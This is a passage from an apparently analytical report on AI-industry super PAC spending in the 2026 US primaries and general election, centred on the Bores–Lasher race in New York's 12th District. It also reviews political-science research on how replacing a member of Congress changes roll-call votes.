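Leading the Future started early. It had spent more than $1 million on ads criticizing Bores by mid-February, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026). Bores's supporters were slower but eventually spent more than twice as much:

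| Date | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $1.95 million | $0.6 million |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| Primary day, June 23 | About $8 million | About $18 million |

The March figures come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* and the early June figures from its *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. The primary-day totals are Politico's count, cited in City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). By early June, the support included $3 million from Jobs and Democracy, $1.9 million from You Can Push Back and nearly $600,000 from Dream NYC. If Jobs and Democracy spent about $13 million in all, as Sledge's total implies, more than three-quarters of it came in the last few weeks. Jobs and Democracy received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from Public First PAC between April and June, according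 to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

Rogelberg reported that Bloomberg contributed $10 million to help Lasher. The money must have gone to an outside group, since it was far above the limit on contributions to candidates. Including Bloomberg's money, outside donors put about $18 million into each side of the race.

The candidates' own campaigns were small by comparison. By June 3, Bores had raised $3.7 million and Lasher $2.6 million. Conway, who finished fifth, had raised the most, at $6.6 million.

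#### What the ads were about

Leading the Future opposed Bores over AI regulation, but its best-known ad was about immigration. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company that supplies Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* describes the ad, in which the narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.

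The charge was partly true. Bores worked at Palantir from November 2014 to March 2019 and by the end helped lead its business with the federal government, according to City & State (2026). He said that he never worked on the ICE contract and that he quit because of it. In January, Bores's side sent a legal letter accusing the super PAC of buying the airtime too late on a Friday for stations to pull the ad that weekend, City & State (2026) reported. Leading the Future's Josh Vlasto replied that Bores was a hypocrite who wanted to hand oversight of AI to "Albany bureaucrats" to please his "doomer supporters." The network's actual objection to Bores was his position on AI oversight, which the ad did not raise.

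By June, ads about Bores were hard to avoid. Three of the five ads in one commercial break during a televised debate were about him, according to Fortune (2026). In its ad, Think Big said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The other two ads supported him. One used a robotic voice to play the AI super PAC "designed to destroy Alex Bores," and the other presented him as a champion of the working class. So his supporters did talk about AI, but mainly to say who was attacking him, not to argue for testing models.

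#### The polls and the result

The early polls differed, and most came from groups with a stake in the race. In late February, Leading the Future's poll had Bores at 11%, while Public First's had him in first place at 20%. Each network told Transformer that its ads were working. In mid-March, Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) put Bores at 19%. Emerson College Polling's May survey, the only independent poll of the full electorate with a disclosed news media sponsor, had Lasher narrowly ahead and 32% of voters undecided.

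| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, February 22–25 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% |
| Public First, February 26–27 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| Conway campaign, February 25–March 2 | 11% | 11% | 25% | 16% |
| Hart, March 9–13 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% |
| Emerson, May 16–17 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% |
| Result, June 23 | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% |

Lasher led Bores by 32% to 21% in another poll, which the Siena Research Institute conducted for AARP (2026) around the start of June. The poll covered only likely voters aged 50 or over.

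Lasher won by 4,303 votes out of 107,890. He carried the Upper West Side comfortably, as expected, and won many Upper East Side precincts that should have favored Bores. Bores did best in the younger parts of the district. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

### Whether AI money decided the New York race

Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he lost by only 4 points. At $1,160 per vote, $8 million of attack ads would have taken about 6,900 votes from him, well over the margin. Without the ads, Bores might have become the nominee if everything else had stayed the same. The estimate probably overstates the ads' effect in one respect, because about a quarter of the money was spent before early March and its effect had probably faded long before anyone voted.

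But Public First was formed to counter Leading the Future, whose main target was Bores. Without the attack, he might never have received $13 million from Public First, or as much help from Larsen. At the same price per vote, Public First's money alone was worth about 11,500 votes, so Bores could easily have done worse in a race that both networks ignored.

Some of Bores's allies credit Leading the Future's attack with his success. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, which advocates AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the group got involved and that the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes" of a seat. West Side Spirit's *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress* reported that Bores also thought the ads were helping voters learn his name. The Information called the result a "Pyrrhic victory" for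 Leading the Future because it had turned a race that should have drawn little attention into national news about AI.

Becoming better known might well have helped Bores. In Hart's March poll, he had the support of 19% of all voters but 38% of those familiar with all four main candidates. That subgroup was small, though, and people who follow a primary closely in March differ from other voters in many ways.

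The single-digit claim is harder to support. The earliest public polls, which put Bores at 9% to 20%, date from February, after the attack had begun. Political insiders already saw Bores and Lasher as the front-runners in March, and Bores had raised more than $2.2 million by the end of 2025, to Lasher's roughly $1.4 million, according to City & State (2026). Some of Bores's money may have come from donors angry about the attack, but his fundraising and standing were not those of a fringe candidate.

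Lasher's rise is a bigger problem for the backlash theory. He rose from between 6% and 19% in late February to 39%, and no AI group attacked him. Between Emerson's poll and the election, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher gained 17. Both probably picked up undecided voters as the campaign went on and the other candidates failed to gain support. Bores would likely have gained a good deal of support even if he hadn't become the AI industry's main target.

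The support for Bores may also have hurt him. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher suggested Bores would be beholden to the tech interests paying for his ads. This let Lasher run against AI money in general while benefiting from an $8 million attack that he had not paid for. Bores could not credibly run against AI money because he had $18 million behind him from AI companies' employees, a crypto billionaire and undisclosed donors.

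The two sides' spending probably mostly cancelled out, so the race is a poor example of either network buying a seat. Each side spent about $18 million, and a large net effect would have required a dollar to be much more effective for one candidate than for the other. Bores's supporters had better timing, since they spent most of their money near the end, while Lasher had a strong local base and endorsements from the retiring congressman and the governor. Lasher was already well ahead in prediction markets in early March, when the AI groups had spent only $2.55 million. The spending could still have had a net effect of a few points in either direction, and 4 points was enough to decide the race.

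The race between Bores and Lasher is an even weaker example of money changing AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the same act as Bores, and after he won he pledged to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation, according to Rogelberg. The networks spent $21.3 million on a race between two supporters of the same law, who would probably have voted alike on AI in the House. Bores was the more experienced advocate for AI safety, so his loss may matter in committee work, and other legislators may have drawn lessons from the attack on him.

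### What the primaries show about each party's voters

Axios noted in May that Leading the Future did better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, which fits Cox's finding that super PAC money was more effective among Republicans. The 2026 races add little evidence for that finding, because the network's record with Democrats included one defeat and its Republican candidates had advantages unrelated to AI. Trump's endorsements also made Republican winners easier to identify in advance. No single figure did the same for Democrats, and in Manhattan even Mayor Zohran Mamdani stayed neutral, though he intervened in the city's other competitive House primaries.

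The Republican primaries did not test voters' views on AI regulation. Kovacevich said in June that the two AI camps had so far fought over the same race only in New York. Republican candidates with AI money generally faced no comparable spending from the other network, and their ads were about Trump, China and conservative values. Their victories therefore don't show whether Republican voters favor light regulation, oppose it or have no opinion. Leading the Future's own polling in May found that 60% of Republican voters had positive views of AI. But in Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who criticized AI super PACs throughout his campaign, won a state Senate race after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

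A clearer test of Democratic voters came from a single rich and unusual district, where Bores and Lasher, who both supported the RAISE Act, won 74% of the vote between them. Leading the Future spent $8 million there but did not argue publicly against AI regulation, presumably because it expected Democrats to reject that argument. In Chicago, La Shawn Ford, who had supported bills to regulate AI, won a primary in March despite opposition from crypto and other groups. Supporting AI rules therefore does not seem to hurt a Democrat in a primary. It is not clearly an advantage either, since Bores built his campaign around AI safety and lost to Lasher, who agreed with him but did not make it the focus of his own campaign.

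## AI money in the November 2026 general election

The two networks that spent $50.7 million on the primaries had put only $8.5 million into the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). The general election should be a useful comparison with the primaries because the donors and many of the candidates were the same, but the ballot now carried party labels, which leave less room for advertising to influence voters. However, most results matched a national swing to the Democrats, which makes the effect of the money very hard to see.

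### How little reached contested races

Sledge calculated from federal filings and independent race ratings that only 5% of the networks' direct spending, about $3 million of $59.2 million, had gone to contested general-election races. The rest of the general-election money, more than $5 million, went to safe seats, where it had little chance of changing who won.

The field experiments would have supported roughly this split between primaries and November. Observers who spoke to Sledge explained it differently, saying the industry had become unpopular. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." The split was not due to a shortage of money. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Leading the Future's network had spent $7.4 million on general-election races by October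 26 and still had $34 million in cash. The network finished with just over $20 million after spending about $10 million on the general election, according to Stan.

Published totals for the whole cycle differ by millions of dollars. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, used Transformer's tracker, which showed $72.3 million from all AI-focused super PACs on November 6. White's tracker showed $79 million across 68 seats. The lower total probably misses some of the industry's spending. It includes $27.9 million from the side that wants light regulation, but White's newsletter, Citation Needed, put Leading the Future's spending alone at $24.7 million by early July. Another $10 million for the general election brings that group's total to nearly $35 million. This is about $7 million more than Transformer's figure for the whole side, a difference close to the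 gap between the two trackers.

### The results

The table shows the competitive general-election races in which one of the two networks supported a candidate. The sums come from Sataua, except those for Graham and Buckhout. They cover the whole cycle, so some of the money went to primaries. Vote shares are as of the day after the election.

| Race | Candidate | Network | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
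| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future | $3.2–4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Florida 25th | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida 25th | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
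| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Estimates for Graham vary the most. Gage found $3.2 million in Transformer's data, while Sataua's $4.8 million includes spending by Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reported nearly $4.1 million, which covered Graham's primary runoff as well as the general election. White also reported that Leading the Future spent all of its $509,000 for Buckhout on her primary. That money may have helped her win the March primary without getting her elected to Congress.

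Leading the Future's record in competitive races depends on which races count as competitive. Gage counts three, all losses, and treats Moskowitz's win separately. Sataua lists Moskowitz's race among the most competitive, which makes the record one win in four. White's counts are larger because they combine AI with crypto and include other groups. One of these, Alliance for a Better Future, is a conservative pro-AI group that spent about $1 million on the losing side in Michigan's Senate race and $810,000 in Maine's. In *Election results*, White defined a competitive race as one that forecasters rated Toss-up or Lean, and found 16. By the morning after the election, news organizations had called 12 of them, and the side with crypto and AI money had lost nine.

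Public First did better overall. Ten of the 17 candidates it backed won, but the results split sharply by party. Gage lists four Democrats among its winners: Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Among the Republicans it backed, Ricketts won, but four others lost: Singer, Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, and Rhett Marques in Alabama.

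### The Democratic wave

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. In the twelve competitive races on White's list, party predicts the outcome better than money does. Democrats won all eleven races in which they had a candidate, and in the twelfth, in Nebraska, Ricketts beat an independent. Crypto and AI groups lost nine of the twelve because they had backed the Republican in those races.

Public First offers the clearest comparison because it spent money supporting candidates from both parties. If its advertising had decided these races, the Republicans it backed should have done about as well as the Democrats. The two groups ran in different districts, so this isn't a controlled test, but the simplest explanation is that the national swing mattered far more than Public First's support.

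Other wealthy donors also lost. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’* that Elon Musk's choice lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Across all races called by mid-November, only 44% of outside money had backed the winner, according to PaidForPolitics' *2026 election results and the money behind them* (2026). Yet the side with more outside money won 227 of 328 two-candidate races. Both figures are compatible with money having a modest effect or none, because donors favor likely winners and underfunded Democrats won some of the most expensive races.

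The AI money may still have helped. Graham, for example, might have lost by more without it. She needed another 2.2 points to draw level, which at Sides and colleagues' rate for Senate races means an advantage of about 5,800 more ads in the average county. Buckhout needed 1.7 points, or about 2,000 ads at the House rate. The money was always unlikely to save these candidates, and smaller effects would be undetectable in a year like this.

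The same caution applies to the groups that did well. Guardrails Alliance and a second super PAC, Tomorrow Together, which a former official of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead, tried to punish candidates friendly to the AI industry. All 11 of their general-election targets lost, but these were only ten people, nine of them Republicans, because both groups opposed Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio. Suppose the wave gave each of those nine an 80% chance of losing regardless of who attacked them. If the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. A national swing affects all the races at once, so the chance of all nine losing would be higher. Gage also warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate.

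The tenth target was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California, who lost after Guardrails Alliance opposed him. A Democratic wave can't explain his loss, but this is only one race, and groups choose their targets partly because they look weak.

Crypto money did better in competitive primaries than in competitive general elections, but this does not confirm that money works better in primaries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that $30.8 million of the $48.5 million that crypto super PACs spent in competitive primaries backed winners. In competitive general elections, Fairshake lost three races out of four. Kalla and Broockman's theory predicts this pattern, but the wave alone would also produce it, because a swing between the parties cannot decide a contest between two members of the same party.

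### How many backed candidates will sit in Congress

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and two more had yet to face theirs. Gage names three general-election losses for the network and says its other wins, except Moskowitz's, were in safe seats. If those three were its only losses, between 22 and 25 of the 28 will sit in the new Congress. The range accounts for the two late primaries and the possibility that the July count did not yet include Graham.

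This may be slightly too high. White found four races in which crypto super PACs helped a favorite win the primary for a safe or likely seat, but the candidate then lost in November. Leading the Future could have suffered similar upsets that Gage did not list. It may also have backed more candidates after July.

Public First can gain at most ten members of Congress, and not all of them owe their nominations to its primary spending. In Rutinel's race, for example, the network spent about $600,000 opposing the Republican incumbent, and Larsen's You Can Push Back supplied $977,000 for Rutinel's primary.

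At least three of the candidates Public First helped win primaries, De La Cruz, Mealer and Marques, lost in November. According to White, the network had spent $960,000 helping Marques win his primary in a district redrawn to favor Republicans. De La Cruz received more than $1 million in support from groups skeptical of AI, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Leading the Future protected more of its investment by choosing safer seats.

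Together the two networks backed roughly 32 to 35 of the new Congress's 535 voting members, or about 6%. Many would have won anyway. Ricketts and Moskowitz were incumbents, as was Ritchie Torres, who was re-elected in a solidly Democratic Bronx seat. The number who hold their seats because of AI money must be much smaller, and could be zero.

### Whether AI money became a liability

Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won in South Carolina, called Graham "Data Center Darline." In her victory speech she said that local people, not "the billionaires or data center companies," should make decisions about their communities (Hendrix, 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*). Democrats also won Senate races in Kansas, where AI groups spent only $81,000, and in Texas, where White lists crypto money but none from AI groups, so AI money may not explain Graham's loss in a reliably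 Republican state.

The attack was part of a much broader campaign theme. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about "tech accountability" in 136 races for Congress or governor between July and the end of October. Democrats ran them in 125 races and Republicans in 28, with some overlap. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and was urging Democrats to keep using the message. Its count is still probably too low, because its monitoring service missed streaming television and some local stations.

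Its definition was broad, however. The search terms included "big tech," "surveillance," "online safety" and "data center," so a race counted if a single ad blamed data centers for high electricity bills. A few ads did attack candidates over their donors, including one in North Carolina that criticized Buckhout for receiving support from an AI super PAC. The count shows that campaigns thought the theme would help them, but not whether it did, because the ads were especially common in the battlegrounds where Democrats were gaining anyway.

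In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, which suggests real hostility. That result is hard to reconcile with Blue Rose Research's finding that AI ranked 29th among 39 issues. People often call an issue important when a pollster asks about it directly, and the NBC question combined AI with data centers. The ballot measures are stronger evidence of hostility, since voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. But voters who oppose a data center won't necessarily oppose a candidate whose supporters include an AI investor.

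Survey experiments have tested whether voters discount an ad once they know who paid for it. Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) found that information about an outside group's donors could weaken its attack ads. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) found that attacks from an unfamiliar group worked better than the same attacks from a candidate, and that disclosing the donors removed this advantage. Attack ads from an AI network with a bland name could therefore become less effective if voters learn who funds it.

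These experiments told participants who the donors were, but most real viewers see only the super PAC's name and depend on a rival or a journalist to publicize who funds it. Party labels should also weaken any backlash in November, as they weaken the effect of advertising, so if AI money does become a liability, it should hurt most in primaries.

So far, AI money has not hurt every candidate it was spent to support. Moskowitz won with Leading the Future's help. In California, tech-funded super PACs mostly succeeded by supporting Democrats in safe districts, although their money became a focus of some races, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026).

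### How the networks explained the result

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," as Stan reported, and Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." Leading the Future's defeats support Public First's claim better than Carson's, because Guardrails Alliance, not Public First, targeted Flint and Buckhout, and most of the Republicans Public First backed lost.

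Leading the Future said it was committed to more than one election cycle and that "2028 will show who actually cares." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A spokesman for Fairshake, whose methods Leading the Future copied, instead told an industry newsletter that the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White's breakdown shows that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

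## How much a legislator's identity changes votes in Congress

When AI money changes a nomination, its effect on policy depends on how differently the two possible members would vote. For a single bill, the replacement effect of one changed seat is:

change in expected votes = chance that the new member votes yes − chance that the other candidate would have voted yes

If a network's candidate has a 90% chance of supporting a bill on model testing and the rival has a 60% chance, electing the network's candidate adds an expected 0.3 votes for the bill. In New York's 12th District, the gain would have been close to zero because Alex Bores and Micah Lasher had both backed the RAISE Act. Nobody can observe how the losing candidate would have voted, so researchers look for seats filled almost by chance.

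### Replacing a member with one from the other party

When one Democrat wins a general election with 50.1% of the vote and another loses with 49.9%, luck probably made the difference, and their districts should otherwise be similar. *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* (Lee, Moretti and Butler, 2004) used such close races to study House elections and voting records from 1946 to 1995. They found that districts just above and just below 50% had similar incomes, education and locations. The share of Black residents differed in one test, which they attributed to a few outliers.

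The study measured how members voted using ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group that picks about 20 prominent votes in each Congress and scores every member from 0 to 100. A higher score means a more liberal record.

Lee and colleagues wanted to separate two ways that elections can influence policy. Voters might "affect" policies by forcing candidates to moderate their positions in order to win. Or they might merely "elect" policies, by choosing between candidates whose positions are already fixed. The test has five steps:

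1. Take the 915 cases in which the Democrat won between 48% and 52% of the vote. Wait for the following election, then look at how each district's representative votes in the Congress after that. Where a Democrat had barely won the first election, these later scores were 21.2 points more liberal than where a Republican had.
2. Go back to the Congress right after the close election. Democrats who had barely won scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans who had barely won.
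3. Measure the advantage of holding the seat. The party that barely won the first election was 48 percentage points more likely to win the second.
4. Multiply the last two figures. If candidates never adjusted their positions, the later scores should differ by 47.6 × 0.48, or about 22.8 points, simply because more of the seats had Democrats in them.
5. Subtract this from the 21.2 points in the first step. The remainder, −1.6, is the part that could come from candidates adjusting to electoral pressure, and it is virtually zero.

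If pressure from voters mattered, a Democrat defending a seat could vote more liberally than a Democrat who had to unseat a Republican, and the remainder would be clearly positive. The test could still have missed a small effect, since the separate estimates for presidential and midterm years had standard errors of about 3 points. But the result held up with many other ratings of members' votes. *A Replication of “Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?”* (Button 2018) reached the same conclusion with newer methods and elections up to 2012.

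A difference of 47.6 points is 9 or 10 votes out of 20. That probably overstates the gap on ordinary votes, because the group chose high-profile ones. Fowler and Hall (2015), in *Long-Term Consequences of Election Results*, instead averaged all roll-call votes from 1947 to 2012. A Republican who barely won a House seat voted conservatively 39.1 percentage points more often than a Democrat who barely won a similar district. So replacing a member with one from the other party changes about 39 votes in every 100.

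Some political scientists doubt that close House elections are random, because some candidates may be better at winning them. Fowler and Hall repeated their analysis in several ways to address this, including leaving out the closest races, and their results hardly changed.

### Replacing a member with one from the same party

A primary in a safe seat cannot produce a 39-point change, because whoever wins it belongs to the same party. Lee and colleagues' figures do not measure the effect of replacing a member with another from the same party, and their model treats a party and its nominee as the same thing. But they noted that if members do not change their positions to suit general-election voters, it matters more who the nominees are, and "primary elections could be more influential than general elections for policy formation." Whether primaries are more influential depends on how much the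 candidates within them differ.

There is good evidence that members' own views strongly affect their votes. Levitt, whose study of rematches found that campaign spending had little effect, estimated in *How Do Senators Vote?* (1996) that a senator's own ideology has the most influence, while voters' preferences get only a quarter of the weight and the national party line has some influence.

Matsusaka (2025), in *When Do Legislators Represent Their Constituents?*, tested the same idea with a better measure of what voters want: the results of referendums that citizens forced on laws their state legislature had just passed. Matsusaka compared 4,192 votes by state legislators on 33 such laws with the referendum results in each legislator's district. Legislators voted with their district's majority 66% of the time. When their ideology conflicted with the majority's view, they followed their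 ideology 72% of the time. They were no more likely to vote with the majority when they held competitive seats, could run again or had more media attention.

Both findings suggest that replacing a legislator changes votes, but they are weaker evidence about replacement within a party. Matsusaka sorted legislators into conservatives and progressives, which is nearly the same as sorting them into Republicans and Democrats. The measure of ideology is also circular, because the scores come from legislators' past votes, which may reflect years of pressure from party leaders. Matsusaka replies that the scores barely move when a legislator's constituency changes, and that a member's successor from the same party can have quite a different score. The second point matters for primaries, but it does not show how large the difference usually is.

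*What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (Hall 2015), a study of House primaries from 1980 to 2010, gives the best clue to how far apart candidates in the same primary are. Hall placed candidates on a left–right scale according to who gave them money, so a candidate whose donors also gave to very conservative members of Congress counts as very conservative. In the median contested primary, the top two candidates were about a third as far apart as the typical Democrat and the typical Republican in the 2011–2012 Congress.

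A change of party changes about 39 votes in every 100. If a third of the distance means a third of the votes, replacing one of these candidates with the other would change about 13. This conversion is crude, and the true figure is probably lower. Donors' choices closely predicted how winners later voted, with a correlation of 0.90, but much of that must come from telling Democrats from Republicans, which is easy. Donors may be much worse at telling one Republican from another.

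Hall's results for safe seats also point to a small effect. In safe Republican seats, nominating the more extreme of two candidates moved the district's later voting record to the right by 0.13 on a scale from roughly −1 to 1. In safe Democratic seats, the change was close to zero. The two candidates in these contests were further apart than usual, so the effect in an ordinary primary should be smaller.

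The figure of 13 in 100 is also an average over every subject Congress votes on. An AI network only needs a nominee who differs from the rival on a handful of AI votes, even if the two agree on taxes and abortion. Two candidates could agree on 95 votes in 100 and disagree on the few about AI, or they could be far apart in ideology and vote the same way on AI. A general measure of ideology doesn't show whether candidates differ on AI, so a network would learn more by asking both of them about a specific AI bill.

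### When the preferred nominee loses in November

A group can also win a primary and end up with a worse member of Congress than if it had lost. Hall compared primaries narrowly won by the more extreme candidate with those narrowly won by the more moderate one. Nominating the extremist cut the party's vote share in the general election by roughly 9 to 13 points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 points or more, so the district's voting record in the next Congress moved away from what the extremist's supporters wanted. The effect was still visible eight years later, because the other party's winner had become an incumbent.

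Primary voters do not seem to guard against this. *Candidate Ideology and Electoral Success* (Hall and Snyder, 2015) found that in House primaries with no incumbent, the more extreme candidates did slightly better.

The penalty almost disappeared in safe seats, which Hall defined as those where the party's presidential candidates averaged more than 60% of the vote. This matters to a group choosing where to spend. Suppose the group's ally has a 90% chance of voting for a testing bill, the ally's primary rival has a 60% chance, and the other party's candidate has a 50% chance.

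| | Safe seat | Competitive seat |
|---|---|---|
| Ally's chance of winning in November | 95% | 25% |
| Primary rival's chance of winning in November | 95% | 60% |
| Expected votes for the bill if the ally is nominated | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Expected votes for the bill if the rival is nominated | 0.595 | 0.56 |
| Gain from nominating the ally | 0.285 | 0.04 |

In the competitive seat, the ally's lower chance of winning in November cancels nearly all of the gain. The extremists Hall studied were far to the left or right, but a candidate can support or oppose AI rules without being either. A network that picks mainstream candidates could avoid that penalty.

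### Party pressure

Even a member with strong opinions may follow the party on a particular vote. Party pressure is hard to measure because members of the same party agree on most things. If 210 Republicans vote together, they may all have voted that way without any pressure.

Snyder and Groseclose (2000), in *Estimating party influence in congressional roll-call voting*, estimated each member's own position from votes in which at least 65% of members were on one side. Party leaders have little reason to press anyone on such lopsided votes, because the result is not in doubt. Snyder and Groseclose then tested whether knowing a member's party improved predictions of close votes. If two members had the same record on lopsided votes but split by party on close ones, party pressure could explain the difference.

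The 1997 working-paper version reported strong evidence of party pressure in both chambers in virtually every Congress from 1871 to 1995. In the House since the Second World War, this pressure appeared especially often on procedural votes, which set the terms of debate for a bill, end debate, or send a bill back to committee. By subject, it was most common on budgets, taxes, social security, welfare and the debt limit. *Party pressure in the U.S. state legislatures* applied a similar method to 27 state chambers and detected party influence on 44% of all votes and 69% of close ones.

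McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal argued that the method places moderate members less accurately than extreme ones. Snyder and Groseclose (2001) rejected this claim in *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting*. A more basic problem is that different kinds of party influence can produce the same estimate. The method is better at detecting that parties matter than at showing how many votes they change. Matsusaka used a version of the method and found only modest and not very robust signs of pressure.

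Still, this pattern makes it harder to change AI law by electing one friendly member at a time. A few new members could swing a close vote, but that is also when party leaders have the most reason to pressure them. Members are freer to vote as they wish when the vote is lopsided, but then a few votes don't change the outcome.

### Whether AI votes follow the person or the party

Three features of AI policy suggest that a member's identity could matter more than usual. First, neither party has a settled position. Even Alex Mealer and Carlos De La Cruz, two Texas Republicans supported by Public First, had different priorities for AI law. Leaders of a divided party may prefer not to force a vote, or may let members vote as they like, and the choice between two candidates of the same party can then matter more.

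Members also have discretion because AI bills are technical. The effect of a bill on model testing might depend on how much computing power brings a model under the law, or on who may sue if a developer violates it. Few voters will hear about such clauses, and even fewer will hold a member to account for them.

Finally, personal experience can change votes on particular issues. The best-known evidence is Ebonya Washington's 2008 study of House members. Among members with the same number of children, the number of daughters is largely a matter of chance, and Washington found that each additional daughter made a member more likely to vote for liberal positions, especially on reproductive rights. Party strategy can hardly explain this effect. By analogy, a member who has built software or investigated AI fraud might see an AI bill differently from a colleague with the same ideology. But careers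 are not random, so their effect is harder to isolate, and no comparable study exists for AI.

Parties that are divided now may not stay divided. If a president or a congressional leader makes preemption a priority, the vote on it could become a test of party loyalty, as budget votes are. Members who arrived with mild views on AI would then have little reason to resist.

Low public attention also gives members more freedom from their voters, but party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists can still influence them. A new member who has never thought about thresholds for computing power will probably take advice from these people, and the rival candidate would have taken the same advice. In that case, electing one instead of the other changes nothing. A network benefits from members' freedom only if its candidate arrives with firm views.

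Constituents' interest in an issue may make little difference to how far apart the parties vote. Fowler and Hall (2016), in *The Elusive Quest for Convergence*, tested whether Democrats and Republicans vote more alike in eight policy areas when their constituents have a strong interest in the subject. They found that members differed just as much on the issues their districts cared about most. This supports the view that members bring their positions with them to Congress, but again it compares members of different parties.

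The most serious obstacle is that members can vote only on bills that reach the floor, and majority-party leaders and committee chairs largely decide which ones do. If they never schedule a testing bill, it makes no difference that 20 new members would have voted for it. House members can force a vote by collecting 218 signatures on a discharge petition. A few determined members of the majority could decide whether a petition succeeds, but most petitions fail because signing one means defying the leadership.

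Leaders can also put AI provisions into a much larger bill. If they attached preemption to the annual defense bill, a member who opposed preemption would have to vote against soldiers' pay to vote against it. Two members with opposite views on AI might then both vote yes, and their recorded votes would look the same. The real choices would have come earlier, when someone decided what went into the bill and whether the House could vote on removing preemption. The House often makes that second decision in a procedural vote, the kind on which Snyder and Groseclose found party pressure most often.

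Replacing a legislator with another from the same party seems likely to matter most on a free-standing AI amendment that leaders have not adopted as their own, and least on a large package that they need to pass. The difference between two candidates could be much more than 13 in 100 on such an amendment if a network has chosen its candidate well, but it could be close to zero on the package.

### Committees, drafting and champions

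Most bills never reach a floor vote, so counting floor votes misses much of what a member can do. A bill normally goes first to a committee, whose members can change it or take no action on it. A member of a 50-person committee has nearly nine times the share of the vote there as in the full House of 435. A committee may also settle details that determine whether an AI law has any effect, such as which models it covers and whether the company or an outsider tests them.

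The choice between Bores and Lasher might have mattered here, because Bores had more experience of AI legislation. A member with that experience might draft a bill, find a Republican cosponsor, notice gaps in the bill's definitions and try again if it fails. A member who simply agrees with AI safety groups might do none of this, and that difference could matter more to the groups than any difference in voting records.

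Members differ in how much they get done. The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman score each member by tracking their bills through five stages: introduction, action in committee, action beyond committee, passage by the chamber and becoming law. Important bills count for more than commemorative ones. Members of the majority party, committee chairs and senior members tend to score highest, which is a reason to expect little at first from someone who has just won an open seat. Party leaders also influence committee assignments, so a network may elect an expert on AI who is then put on the agriculture committee.

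However, new members often stay in Congress for years. Fowler and Hall found that when chance gives a House seat to one party, that party is still more likely than not to hold it a decade later. The effect was larger in open seats, whose winners tend to be younger, and smaller in state legislatures with term limits. They concluded that the effect came mainly from individual members who keep winning re-election, not from lasting party loyalty. If so, the winner of a primary for an open seat should also tend to keep the seat. A member with an 85% chance of returning after each term would serve for about 13 years on average, long enough to gain seniority and perhaps chair a committee.

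Members of Congress seem to keep the positions they arrived with. Fowler and Hall found no sign that House members moved toward their districts' preferences over time. That helps a group that has correctly judged a candidate's deepest commitments. It may help less on AI, because in ten years Congress may face questions that no candidate in 2026 had considered. A candidate's general attitude to regulating powerful companies might then predict their later votes better than their answer about any current bill.

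### New allies or old ones

A group with limited money can try to elect new allies or support incumbents. Supporting incumbents is safer, since they usually win and already have votes, committee seats and a record. Electing new allies could change more, because an incumbent who would have won anyway will cast the same votes unless the money itself changes their conduct.

In *Campaign Agendas and Issue Group Strategy in Congressional Primaries*, Meisels examined how issue groups make this choice. Meisels collected the policy pages of candidates' websites from every House primary between 2016 and 2022. Of 6,274 candidacies, 3,816 had a website with positions on issues. Meisels then matched these with donations from political action committees in nine issue areas, including guns, abortion, the environment and Israel.

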